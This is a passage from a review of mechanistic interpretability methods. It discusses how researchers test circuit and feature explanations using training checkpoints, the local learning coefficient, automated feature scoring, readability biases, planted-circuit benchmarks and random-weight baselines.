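| 1,400 to 9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | Still high | The Clock forms |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly | Weight decay removes the memorized answers |

Tests on the finished network showed that it needs the five circles and does better without the rest of its output. Checkpoints from training also show that this mechanism formed gradually, well before the jump in accuracy, and that the network first answered the training sums in another way. If the five circles were an incidental pattern, it would be hard to explain why the network came to depend on them for the training sums while its training error stayed flat.

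Progress measures don't rule out every rival explanation. Restricted loss should also fall as a Pizza network forms. The extra factor in the Pizza algorithm's scores averages about 0.64 over all pairs of inputs, so the terms that restricted loss keeps would still give the right answer the highest score. Barez and colleagues note that researchers typically derive progress measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages of training. Nanda and colleagues needed the final network to know which five circles to track, and they could not predict when the jump would come.

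An explanation of training is easier to test when it predicts something researchers have not yet seen. Barez and colleagues describe work by Varma and colleagues (2023), who explained grokking as competition between a memorizing circuit and a generalizing circuit, which weight decay favours to different degrees. This explanation predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned the general rule goes back to memorizing when training continues on too few examples, and experiments confirmed it. This is good evidence for two competing mechanisms, but the generalizing circuit could use either the Clock or the Pizza algorithm.

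### Suppressing a structure during training

A more direct test is to stop a structure from forming and see what the network fails to learn. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues did this in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), using BERT-type models, which learn by filling in hidden words. Some attention heads in these models attend from a word to its grammatical relatives, such as from an object to its verb. This pattern appeared abruptly at around 20,000 training steps, and scores on a grammar test began to climb soon afterwards. The order suggests that the pattern supports the models' grammatical ability, but across runs with different seeds, models with more of the pattern did not do better on the grammar test.

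They therefore added a term to the training objective equal to a constant λ times the attention between grammatically related words. A positive λ suppresses the pattern and a negative one promotes it. The table gives averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps. In the grammar test, the model picks the correct sentence from a pair, so guessing scores 50%.

| Attention pattern during training | Error on hidden words | Grammar test |
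|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the pattern is necessary for grammatical ability to develop. Their results support a weaker claim, since models without the pattern kept about 70% of their advantage over guessing, and they acknowledge that a model eventually finds other ways to represent some of these abilities. The last row suggests that the pattern also competes with some other useful strategy early in training, although the advantage of briefly suppressing the pattern faded in longer runs.

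This test avoids a weakness of ablation. A model that never had the pattern cannot have come to depend on it, so its lower score is not caused by removing a part it relied on. But the test compares two different networks. Suppose the OR network, whose nodes A and B both copy the input, were trained with A forbidden. It would learn to use B and answer everything correctly, but that would not show that the ordinary network ignores A. A large loss of ability is therefore more informative than a small one. The penalty may also suppress more than the intended pattern, because grammatically related words are often close together and a model could have other reasons to attend to nearby words.

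### One algorithm, changing parts

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, tracked circuits through ordinary training. They studied Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, each with 154 checkpoints across 300 billion training tokens. At each checkpoint they used EAP-IG to find the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance on each of four simple tasks, including "John and Mary".

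The parts changed a good deal during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head in the fifth layer began copying the correct name after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model's performance held steady. The main head for continuing sequences, such as following "11" with "12", also lost that role late in training as another head gained it.

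To see whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues worked out how the finished model does the "John and Mary" task. It uses the same three steps as GPT-2 Medium: detecting the repeated name, passing this on through inhibition heads, and choosing the answer. For each step, they disabled the heads responsible and divided the effect by that of disabling every component that could influence the same point in the network. After the circuit had formed, these ratios were stable and generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that choose the answer. The same held in models up to 2.8 billion parameters, with small differences such as an extra type of head in the larger ones.

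Two teams that studied different checkpoints could thus list different heads, and each could be right about its own checkpoint. A claim about the algorithm would stay true for more of training. But Tigges and colleagues tested only whether the algorithm they found at the end of training was also present earlier, so a rival algorithm with the same three steps would pass the same test. They also warn that results may differ on harder tasks, which allow more solutions, and that they studied only one family of models, Pythia.

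Other parts of a language model also change what they do during training. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) tracked two kinds of heads that help models learn from examples in a prompt. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came next, while function-vector heads encode the task that the examples illustrate. Many function-vector heads first behaved like induction heads, but no induction heads began as function-vector heads. Labelling these function-vector heads by their original role would therefore misdescribe what they do in the trained model. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compared features across checkpoints of Pythia-1B and found that detectors for grammatical categories replaced detectors for particular tokens, even after accuracy had levelled off, so steady behaviour is weak evidence that the mechanism has stayed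 the same.

### Detecting change without an explanation

Progress measures need a proposed mechanism. Developmental interpretability studies how structure forms during training, but one of its aims is to detect changes before anyone knows what has changed. Its main tool is the local learning coefficient (LLC), which comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many settings of the weights give the same behaviour.

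Let V(ε) be the volume of weight settings near the trained ones whose loss is within ε of the trained loss. As ε shrinks, apart from a logarithmic factor,

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

and the exponent λ is the LLC. Suppose a network has two weights, and moving them by *u* and *v* raises the loss by u² + v². The settings within ε form a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss rises by (u + v)² instead, changes that cancel cost nothing. The settings then form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, and λ is ½. A lower LLC means that the weights have more freedom to vary without harm.

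Nobody can measure this volume directly in a network with millions of weights. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) set out the measure for neural networks, and researchers estimate it by sampling:

estimated λ = nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss of the trained network)

Here *n* is the number of training examples and β controls how strongly sampling is biased towards low loss. The sampler takes training steps with added noise and a pull that keeps it near the trained weights. The more the weights can change without raising the loss much, the lower the estimate. The sampler is not guaranteed to converge, as *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) points out, and tuning it can take a lot of resources.

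*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang et al., 2024) estimated the LLC throughout the training of a two-layer language model with 3 million parameters. The paper divided training into stages at the points where the LLC briefly levelled off, then looked for changes in the model that matched each stage.

| Stage | Training steps | Matching change |
|---|---|---|
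| 1 | 0 to 900 | Predicts from the current token alone |
| 2 | 900 to 6,500 | Learns common short phrases and starts to use word position |
| 3 | 6,500 to 8,500 | Forms heads that attend to the previous token |
| 4 | 8,500 to 17,000 | Forms induction heads |
| 5 | After 17,000 | None found |

The heads that form in stages 3 and 4 make up one circuit, so the LLC marked the formation of a mechanism that other researchers had found by intervention. The match is suggestive, but Hoogland and colleagues looked for changes after drawing the stage boundaries, and *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) still lists the main change in the fifth stage as undetermined. Researchers also have to work out what changed at each stage, because the LLC shows only that something did.

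Ji, Wang and Sun ran a more demanding test in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (November 2026). They used interventions to identify a circuit of 26 heads and MLP blocks that helps Pythia-1B close brackets. At each of the 154 checkpoints, they then compared the geometry around the weights of each of the 144 components with the effect of removing that component. The standard sampler moved weights by several times their usual size, which changed the model's predictions, so they kept their own samples within a region where predictions stayed almost the same.

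Changes in the steepness of the loss around a component's weights correlated with changes in the effect of removing it, with a median correlation of 0.51. Most of this correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model, because comparing each component's steepness with the typical removal effect across all components gave 0.50. The correlation was also nearly as high for components outside the circuit (0.49) as for those in it (0.56). At the final checkpoint, ranking components by LLC gave a similar order to ranking them by removal effect, with a correlation of 0.64, but the correlation fell to 0.16 on brackets in natural text.

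Ji and colleagues also found that the geometric measure, like single ablations, misses redundancy. The eight heads in the first layer back one another up, so removing all of them does far more damage than the separate removals suggest. Over training, the summed steepness for the eight heads followed the sum of the separate effects (0.71) but not the effect of removing them together (0.03).

### Which algorithm does the training data favour?

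Singular learning theory also predicts that if two solutions fit the data equally well, a Bayesian learner favours the one with the lower LLC. The odds are roughly *n* raised to the difference between the two LLCs, where *n* is the number of training examples. With 10,000 examples and a difference of ½, the odds are about 100 to 1. Applying this to a real network assumes that ordinary training behaves like Bayesian learning, which remains a hypothesis.

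Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, tested the idea on small transformers that judge whether a string of brackets is valid. One rule accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other also requires correct nesting. The training data left out strings such as ")(", on which the rules disagree, so both rules fit the data perfectly. Wang and Murfet estimated how each training example affects the LLC of each solution, then retrained 100 networks on data with more of the examples expected to disfavour nesting. All 100 learned the counting rule. Examples intended to favour nesting raised the networks' average accuracy on the left-out strings from 31% to 50%, but by lowering the LLC of the nesting solution rather than raising the LLC of the counting solution as intended.

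Evidence of this kind gives a researcher reasonable prior odds for a network that nobody has examined. On the original data, most networks learned to count but some learned to nest, so a prediction based on these odds can be wrong for a particular network. Testing that network on a few of the left-out strings would show which it learned, without any training history. The prior matters more when rival mechanisms compute the same function, because no input can then distinguish them. Wang and Murfet did not test that case.

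### Which rivals can checkpoints exclude?

Checkpoints are most decisive when the rival explanation is a claim about training. Saphra gives an example from her own work, in which text classifiers trained with different seeds fell into clusters that generalized differently. Training might have trapped the networks in separate solutions, or one cluster might have contained slower networks that would eventually join the other. Intermediate checkpoints showed that some networks did move to the better cluster, but those near the centre of a cluster became more firmly attached to it over time, so slowness alone could not explain the clusters.

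Checkpoints can also refute the claim that a structure first produced a behaviour, by showing that the behaviour came earlier. This order does not show that the structure is irrelevant now, because it may have started producing the behaviour later. If two rival pathways form at the same time, as all four neurons might in the XOR network, their timing does not help to choose between them.

All of this requires weights saved during training. Tigges and colleagues say that the lack of large model families like Pythia limits this research. Even Pythia has few checkpoints from the critical periods. Only three of its 154 checkpoints fall between about 2 and 8 billion tokens, when the heads that copy names formed. To see this in more detail, a researcher would have to repeat that part of the training run with the same data in the same order and save the weights more often.

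## How much does the wish for a readable explanation decide?

Researchers look for readable explanations because one that nobody can follow doesn't help anyone understand the network. They seldom list readability among their criteria, but it influences which explanations they consider before they run any test. A correct explanation that people would find hard to read may therefore never be tested.

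### Choices before the first test

In the algorithm-first approach, researchers can only test algorithms that someone has thought of. Méloux and colleagues point out that there is no systematic way to choose them, and that earlier work proposed a few by hand. Someone who considered only the methods of addition taught in schools would never have tried rotating points around a circle, which some small transformers do to perform modular addition.

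Convenience also influences which parts researchers study. Attention heads and MLP blocks have names and clear boundaries, but Gauderis and colleagues note that these boundaries need not match steps a person could understand. SAEs replace these parts with features, but the features depend on the sparsity setting. The SAEs trained on handwritten digits, for example, found whole digits at some settings and small fragments at others. A researcher who adjusts the setting until the features look familiar is choosing a dictionary for its readability. The setting α in parameter decomposition allows the same kind of choice.

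Readability can also determine which features researchers count. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) looks for SAE features related to unusual behaviours in fine-tuned language models. It ranks up to 150 of the most active features and reports the share that are relevant, excluding those without a label on Neuronpedia, a public website of feature descriptions. If 30 of 150 features had no label and 12 of the other 120 were relevant, the reported share would be 10%, but the share among all 150 could be anywhere from 8% to 28%. The paper states this exclusion, so readers can take it into account.

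### How a feature gets its score

Nobody can read thousands of features by hand, so researchers usually have language models describe and score them:

1. Collect passages in which the feature is highly active.
2. Give them to a language model, which writes a short description, such as "names of months".
3. Give the description and some new passages to a second language model, the scorer, without showing it how active the feature is.
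4. Compare the scorer's predictions with the feature's real activity.

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, compared four versions of the last two steps.

| Method | What the scorer does | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Estimates the feature's activity on every token | Correlation between estimated and real activity |
| Detection | Judges whether each passage activates the feature | How well the judgements separate active from inactive passages |
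| Fuzzing | Judges whether marked tokens fit the description | How well the judgements separate right marks from wrong ones |
| Purity | Rates how well ordinary passages fit the description | Whether the feature is most active on the passages that fit |

For detection and fuzzing, a common score is

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of active passages judged correctly + share of inactive passages judged correctly)

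so guessing gives 0.5. Suppose a feature is active equally often on names of months and on closing brackets, and its description mentions only the months. The scorer recognizes half of the active passages and rejects all the inactive ones, for a score of 0.75. A feature that is active only on months can score 1, even if the network relies on both features equally.

Features therefore score high if one short sentence can describe them, and lower if they respond to several unrelated things or follow a pattern with no ordinary name. A description that is too broad lowers the score only slightly, however. If a feature is active only on "March", the description "names of months" will still do well in detection, because the random comparison passages seldom mention other months. All four methods also test only what makes a feature active, not what the network does with it.

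### High scores without a description

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found rules that score well without a good description, which a good score should at least require. Neuronpedia stores fuzzing results for features of GPT-2 small. The passages where a feature is active are 17 tokens long, and activity usually peaks on the ninth. Chen's rule answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked. Across 500 random features, it had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, while the language models that had read the descriptions averaged 0.838.

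Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software. When Chen assumed instead that the marks on inactive passages fell at random, the rule scored 0.880, which is not reliably better than the language models. But a rule that uses only the number of marks, not their positions, scored 0.969. Simulation had a similar weakness. An OpenAI benchmark lists each neuron's most active passages first, and a rule that predicts activity on the first five passages and nowhere else had a correlation of 0.227 with the real activity, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4 using the descriptions.

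These rules do not show that the language models got their scores in the same way. In the few cases where the ninth-token rule was wrong, the language models rarely made the same mistake. To measure what the descriptions contribute, Chen cut passages at random points and gave a scorer either the right description or one randomly swapped in from another feature. The correlation with real activity was 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with the swapped ones. Descriptions carry information about when a feature is active, but measuring how much requires a baseline like this.

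Scores also vary with choices that have nothing to do with the feature. When van der Ben and colleagues reworded the descriptions for Pythia-160M, stable differences between features accounted for 86% of the variation in simulation scores. When they drew a different random sample of active passages, that share was about zero. For simulation, detection and purity, the ten best features on one sample overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as chance would predict. The choice of random sample accounted for 59% of the variation in simulation scores, and the design of the SAE for less than 7%. A researcher who kept only the highest-scoring features would therefore be choosing them largely by chance.

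### Readable features and causal effects

Even a reliable score might not identify the features that matter to the network. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three language models and compared each SAE's readability score, which came from detection, with its steering score. The steering score measured how well adding a feature's direction to the model's activity made the model write about the feature's concept while following instructions and writing fluently.

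Wang and colleagues ranked the SAEs by how readable their features were and by how well they worked for steering. They compared the two rankings with Kendall's coefficient, which is 1 if the rankings agree on every pair of SAEs and −1 if they disagree on every pair. It was 0.298, so the SAE with the more readable features was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs. The coefficient varied with sparsity. It was 0.54 among SAEs with about 50 active features, 0.18 at 160 and −0.22 at 520, and only the first of these three differed clearly from zero. When they selected the features that most changed the model's confidence about the next token, the coefficient fell to about zero. Part of that drop might come from the selection, because strong features differ less from one another.

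The steering score depends on how well a feature is described as well as on its causal effect, though, because the judge needs a named concept to look for. A feature with a large effect and a poor description would score badly. This should make readable features look more useful than they are, yet the link between readability and steering score was weak. Wang and colleagues also compared averages for whole SAEs, which can hide how readability and causal effect relate among the features of one SAE.

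Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, explain why observing a network's activity is not enough to establish how it responds to interventions. They studied scores that rank features by how their activity varies with a behaviour, without using written descriptions. An intervention can produce patterns of activity that ordinary text does not, so two networks could have the same activity on all ordinary text and still respond differently to the same intervention. A description written from the passages that activate a feature relies on the same kind of evidence, so the argument should apply to it too.

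In an example from Guo and colleagues, the model Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Removing the feature that their observational method ranked first barely changed this probability, while removing the feature it ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. They picked this example afterwards as an illustration, but they also tested many removals across four combinations of model and SAE. Gradients correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with only 17% to 35% for a line fitted to the observed activity.

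In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang (2026) removed the same feature in many contexts and compared the changes in the model's output. Few features had a consistent effect in one direction. Features tied to fixed information, such as facts, had more regular effects than features involved in operations that depend on context. A one-sentence description of what turns a feature on may leave out most of what the feature does.

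### One neuron, three meanings

Patterns that people can read may not reflect the network. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most strongly activate individual neurons in the last layer of BERT, an early Google language model. Neuron 221 seemed to have a clear meaning until they searched a different collection of texts.

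| Source of the sentences | What most activated neuron 221 |
|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | Questions about the meaning of songs |
| Passages from Wikipedia | Historical events, in sentences that begin with a date |
| Novels | Characters taking an object out of a bag, pocket or coat |

To test how common this was, two annotators looked for a pattern in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set contained a direction's most activating sentences or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of all the neurons, and 14% of the sets of random sentences. Readability therefore gave no reason to prefer neurons over arbitrary directions as units.

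Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion to three causes. The collections occupy different regions of BERT's activity, so the sentences at the far end of any direction are about different subjects in each collection. BERT also gives similar sentences similar activity, so the top ten sentences tend to resemble one another whatever the direction. Finally, people see patterns that aren't there. As evidence, one annotator recorded about three times as many patterns per set as another.

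Some directions did have a consistent meaning. Within a single collection, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily along a neuron for 23% to 30% of the word-neuron pairs checked. This held in all four collections for 1.9% of pairs, far more than chance would produce but a small fraction of the share found within a single collection.

Later researchers have tried to avoid the illusion by using mixed texts. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studied neurons that predict a particular next token and drew its examples from a collection with many sources. The examples that activated each neuron most came from at least two of those sources. According to the paper, the illusion could still occur if a neuron reaches its maximum activation in only one kind of text.

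Using mixed texts has not removed the problem for SAE features. van der Ben and colleagues found that simulation scores changed almost completely between text collections. Some of this change may reflect real differences, because a feature for program code should score differently on Wikipedia. But the ten best features overlapped less than chance would predict even between two collections of general web text. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work by Heap and colleagues in which SAEs found apparently readable features in transformers with random weights. A feature's readability is therefore weak evidence that the network learned it.

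### Why people expect one simple account

Psychologists have measured how strongly people prefer simple explanations. Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, told students about an alien with two symptoms. Either one disease had caused both, or two diseases had each caused one. With no information about how common the diseases were, 96% chose the single disease as the most satisfying explanation.

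That could be sensible if all the diseases are equally rare, so a second experiment gave students their frequencies. In one version, 50 of 750 aliens had the single disease, while 610 and 620 had the other two. If the diseases are independent, about 67% of aliens have both common diseases and 7% have the rare one, but over a third of students still chose the rare disease as the explanation. As a group, the students treated the simpler explanation as about four times as likely as the frequencies implied. In a further experiment, people who had chosen a simple but unlikely explanation tended to overestimate how common its cause was.

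Two tests that each favour the complicated explanation by 2 to 1 would cancel a fourfold preference for the simpler one, so a researcher who writes down both explanations and keeps testing should overcome the preference. Such a preference does much more harm before testing, when it determines which explanations anyone writes down.

People do not always prefer simple explanations. Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and complexity preferences in causal explanation*, note that simple explanations often fit the data less well. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* found, with 544 adults, that the preference was strongest when two separate effects could be explained by either one cause or two, and that it reversed under another causal structure. *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching* reports Zemla and colleagues'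 argument that the preference may partly reflect artificial scenarios like the alien's.

People also tend to overestimate how well they understand mechanisms. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes experiments in which Rozenblit and Keil asked people to rate their understanding of things like zippers and can openers, then to explain step by step how some of them work. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. A researcher who reads a list of feature labels may likewise feel they understand the network until they have to predict what it will do.

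Alison Gopnik's chapter in *Explanation and Cognition* compares explanation's role in forming theories to orgasm's role in reproduction. The satisfaction of explaining something encourages people to look for causes, but they can feel it without having a correct theory. Méloux and colleagues cite Gopnik among others when they trace the expectation of a single explanation partly to human psychology. They also mention that people want a definite conclusion and prefer accounts that unite separate observations.

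This explains why people would expect a network to have a single mechanism whether or not it has one, so the expectation is not evidence for one. It doesn't show that the network lacks one. Philosophers who accept several explanations of one event usually mean explanations that answer different questions. That doesn't resolve the conflicts Méloux and colleagues found, because their candidate explanations all answered the same question.

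### Readability as a stated requirement

There is a good case for requiring explanations to be readable. *The Dead Salmons* cites research suggesting that people can mentally simulate only a handful of interacting parts. An explanation with thousands of parts may be correct and still give nobody any insight. For example, a copy of the network's weights describes the network accurately but doesn't help people understand it, which is why they want interpretability.

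Whether an explanation is readable depends on the reader's concepts and purposes, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept. For example, in the dispute over how networks compose permutations, the account that reconciled the two rival explanations used four-dimensional vectors, which a mathematician would find much easier to follow than most people would.

*The Dead Salmons* recommends that researchers state which explanations they allowed, so that readers can treat the restriction as an assumption rather than a finding. If the remaining error is large, the readable explanations may all be wrong. They may also all be wrong when the error is small, if the tests are as narrow as checking ordinary outputs was for the OR network.

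Readable explanations might all be wrong if networks use concepts that people lack. Gauderis and colleagues discuss the opposite assumption, that people can understand most of the important behaviour of an intelligent system, within some limit on its complexity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this explanatory optimism. The argument for it, which Gauderis and colleagues present as a conjecture, is that a network and a person who solve the same problem probably exploit the same regularities. Networks that learned modular addition suggest a middle position, since they use trigonometry that people already knew but did not expect to find there. People can also learn new concepts, so an explanation that is unreadable now may become readable later.

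### Testing for a hidden preference

Researchers can check whether a preference for readable explanations costs them accuracy:

1. Collect the candidates before rating their readability, and include features and circuits that nobody has managed to describe.
2. Rate how readable each one is, subtracting the score that a shuffled description would get.
3. Match readable and unreadable candidates for size and for how often they are active.
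4. Use every candidate to predict the results of the same untried interventions, computing the predictions from its parts and not from its description.
5. Compare the errors.

If the readable candidates predict better, readability is some guide to the mechanism. If the two groups predict equally well, readability is a matter of taste, and choosing a readable explanation loses no accuracy. If the readable ones predict worse, the difference is the accuracy lost by choosing an explanation people can follow. Wang and colleagues came close to this test, but they compared whole SAEs and used a steering score that depends on the descriptions.

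How much accuracy a readable explanation loses depends on what researchers use it to predict. In one candidate explanation of the two-neuron XOR network, P computes OR and Q computes AND, with 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". A less readable candidate gives the formulas P = max(0, a + b) and Q = max(0, a + b − 1), with output P − 2Q. Both correctly predict whether the output is "true" or "false" on all 32 swaps of P or Q between inputs. When they have to predict the output as a number, the formulas are right on all 32 swaps and the gates on only 20. For example, copying P from (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1) makes the output 2, but the gates predict 1. For someone who needs only the true-or-false answer, the gates are as good as the formulas and much easier to remember.

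## How do the constraints fare when the mechanism is known?

The most direct way to test whether a constraint favours the right explanation is to apply it to a network whose mechanism researchers already know. They can choose an algorithm and then build or train a network to run it. They can also use a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, so any learned mechanism that a method finds there is a false positive.

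### Planting a mechanism

Tracr (Lindner et al., 2023) compiles short programs into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to what attention heads and MLP blocks can do. The compiler assigns each step to a component, so the right circuit is known.

Compiled transformers look little like trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most of a compiled transformer's weights and activations are zero and that no features share neurons. They therefore trained 86 small transformers by gradient descent, each to follow a given circuit. Of these circuits, 85 came from Tracr programs and one was a simplified version of the "John and Mary" circuit.

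Gupta and colleagues' training method extends an older one that swaps the activity of the chosen parts between inputs and penalizes the network when its output doesn't change as the algorithm's would. Suppose one part is meant to compute 3x + 2. The older method allows two other parts to add *x* and subtract *x*, because the two cancel. The new method also swaps the parts that the algorithm doesn't use and penalizes any error this causes. Swapping only the part that adds *x* gives a wrong output, so training removes its effect.

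The planted mechanism is still only partly known. When Gupta and colleagues zeroed parts instead of swapping their activity, parts outside the circuit affected the output. They suggest that the circuits may not be entirely true, though many researchers also consider zero ablation unreliable. The training also fixes what each component computes but not how. If the algorithm needs an MLP block to compute XOR, the block could use neurons P and Q, X and Y, or all four, and the benchmark would count any of these as correct.

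### Recovering the planted circuit

Most searches score every connection, so benchmarks check whether the planted connections get the highest scores. The usual measure is the edge AUROC, the chance that a random connection from the circuit outranks a random connection from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest figures. A graph neural network, which processes data arranged as nodes and connections, was trained to recognize planted circuits in 25 cases and tested on 16 others. Its median AUROC was 0.946, and a quarter of the cases scored below about 0.84. A second method, trained separately on each transformer to find the connections that preserve its output, had a median of 0.950.

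These scores can hide large errors. Suppose a network has 1,000 connections, 20 of them in the circuit. A search that ranks 19 of the 20 at the top and the other at the very bottom has an AUROC of 0.95. So does a search that ranks 49 wrong connections first and all 20 right ones immediately after. Keeping the top 20 connections recovers 19 of the right ones in the first case and none in the second.

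The graph network also has a preference, which it learned from planted circuits. This is a sensible way to get one, because its accuracy on new cases can be measured. But the preference reflects what circuits look like in this benchmark, and it could mislead if circuits in ordinary language models look different. Tan and colleagues limit their conclusions to planted cases and know of no established way to get provably correct circuits for real transformers.

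Stability between seeds would not have helped a researcher choose between the two gradient-based searches, EAP and EAP-IG. Tan and colleagues found that each search's results barely changed from seed to seed. But on the main InterpBench transformers, Gupta and colleagues found that EAP recovered the circuits poorly, while EAP-IG did about as well as ACDC, which removes connections one at a time.

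### Is the smallest faithful circuit the planted one?

For ordinary models, benchmarks have to rely on faithfulness and size. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) runs each search at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and measures how far faithfulness is from 1 across those sizes. A search does well if even its small circuits behave like the full model. The best searches either estimated each connection's effect or learned which connections to keep. The benchmark also uses AUROC to score searches on a transformer with a planted "John and Mary" circuit. Comparing the two scores on that transformer would show whether the search that does best on faithfulness and size also recovers the planted circuit best.

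Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, asked a related question. They applied three formal tests to two circuits compiled with Tracr and four that researchers had discovered in trained transformers:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half of the inputs, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points.
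- **Independence:** once the circuit is knocked out, the performance of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the full model's.
- **Minimality:** removing any connection should matter more than removing one from a random path that the researchers added to the circuit. A connection fails if the test shows that it does not beat at least 90% of these additions.

| Circuit | Origin | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
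|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a sequence | Tracr | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Proportion of x's so far | Tracr | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continue a repeated pattern | Small trained transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Name the next variable in a Python docstring | Small trained transformer | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| "John and Mary" | GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Complete a year with a later one | GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

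The discovered circuits were far from random. For example, the two from GPT-2 small were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model. But Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the connections in the year circuit, and about a fifth of those in the "John and Mary" circuit, with little loss of faithfulness.

These results show that two planted circuits are minimal, but not that a minimal circuit is likely to be the planted one. The docstring circuit gives reason to doubt the second claim, because it passes the minimality test but fails the tests of equivalence and independence. Those two tests also have a weakness that Shi and colleagues acknowledge, which is that a circuit passes when the data reveal no problem. They did not study how often the tests miss a real one.

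The Tracr circuits are also unsurprisingly minimal, since people write programs without spare steps and the compiler isn't designed to add backups. If every planted part is necessary and nothing else affects the output, the smallest faithful circuit will normally be the planted one. The benchmark therefore supports minimality because it lacks the redundancy that makes minimality fail. The true circuit of the OR network, {A, B}, would fail the minimality test. So a discovered circuit that fails might contain useless connections, or it might correctly include a backup. Testing programs with deliberate backups would show how often minimality discards part of a mechanism.

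### Explanations with planted errors

Researchers can also start with a correct explanation, break it on purpose, and check which scores detect the error. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) did this with more than thirty scores and ten systems, including a gas, a gene network, a microprocessor and a Tracr transformer. For each system, the paper took the accepted high-level explanation, built the alignment map by hand, and made invalid versions. It also added six cases in which the error is invisible in ordinary outputs or appears only under particular interventions.

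They also introduced their own score, the causal abstraction error (CAE). To compute it, they intervene on several variables at once and put random values into the unmapped parts, which the explanation treats as irrelevant.

| Score | Errors detected, out of six |
|---|---|
| IIA | 2 |
| CAE without the test of unmapped parts | 4 |
| Full CAE | 6 |

Description length was among the scores that did not consistently detect the errors. This is unsurprising, because the benchmark's version adds a complexity penalty to the error on ordinary outputs, and the designers had chosen errors that such outputs don't reveal. The result doesn't show whether description length would choose well among explanations that have already passed causal tests.

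Random values in unmapped parts can also count against a correct explanation. In the toy network with the dormant neuron h₂, the correct explanation is that h₃ alone carries the signal, but putting random values into h₂ changes the output and worsens the explanation's score. Méloux and colleagues saw a similar effect in one of their six cases, where testing the unmapped parts raised the error of the valid explanation and made the invalid one harder to detect.

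In most cases about 30 interventions were enough to detect an invalid explanation, but rare errors require more. Méloux and colleagues compiled transformers that rank the items in a list, and compared the correct explanation with one that fails only when the first item is the smallest. In a list of 15 items this happens one time in 15, so a researcher needs 44 random tests for a 95% chance of seeing it. The number of tests they needed grew in proportion to the length of the list, as this reasoning predicts. They conclude that this number depends on how rare the error is and not on the size of the transformer.

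Two limits matter for neural networks. Of the ten systems, only the gene network and a logic circuit have unmapped parts, so the Tracr transformer did not exercise the test that made the difference in the six cases. Also, CAE evaluates an explanation together with its alignment map, so it cannot by itself rule out a map contrived to pass, like those that fit algorithms to random networks.

### Networks that have learned nothing

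Random networks show how well a method scores when there is no learned mechanism to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this comparison into a statistical test. A researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to B copies with random weights, then computes

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well as the trained network) ÷ (B + 1)

If 4 of 100 random copies match the trained network, p is 5/101, or just under 0.05. The smallest possible p is about 0.0099 with 100 copies and 0.048 with 20. Testing many places at once takes more copies. A researcher who tests 12 layers with the standard Bonferroni correction, which divides the 0.05 threshold by 12, needs at least 239 copies.

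The paper tried the test on probes, simple models trained to read information from a network's activity. It used 100 random copies for each task.

| Information | Network | Random copies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | BERT | All weights random | Every layer beat guessing, but none reliably beat the random copies |
| Each word's part of speech | BERT | All weights random | Only the middle layers beat the random copies |
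| Latitude and longitude of a named place | Pythia-160M | Original word representations kept, later layers random | The final layers clearly beat the random copies |

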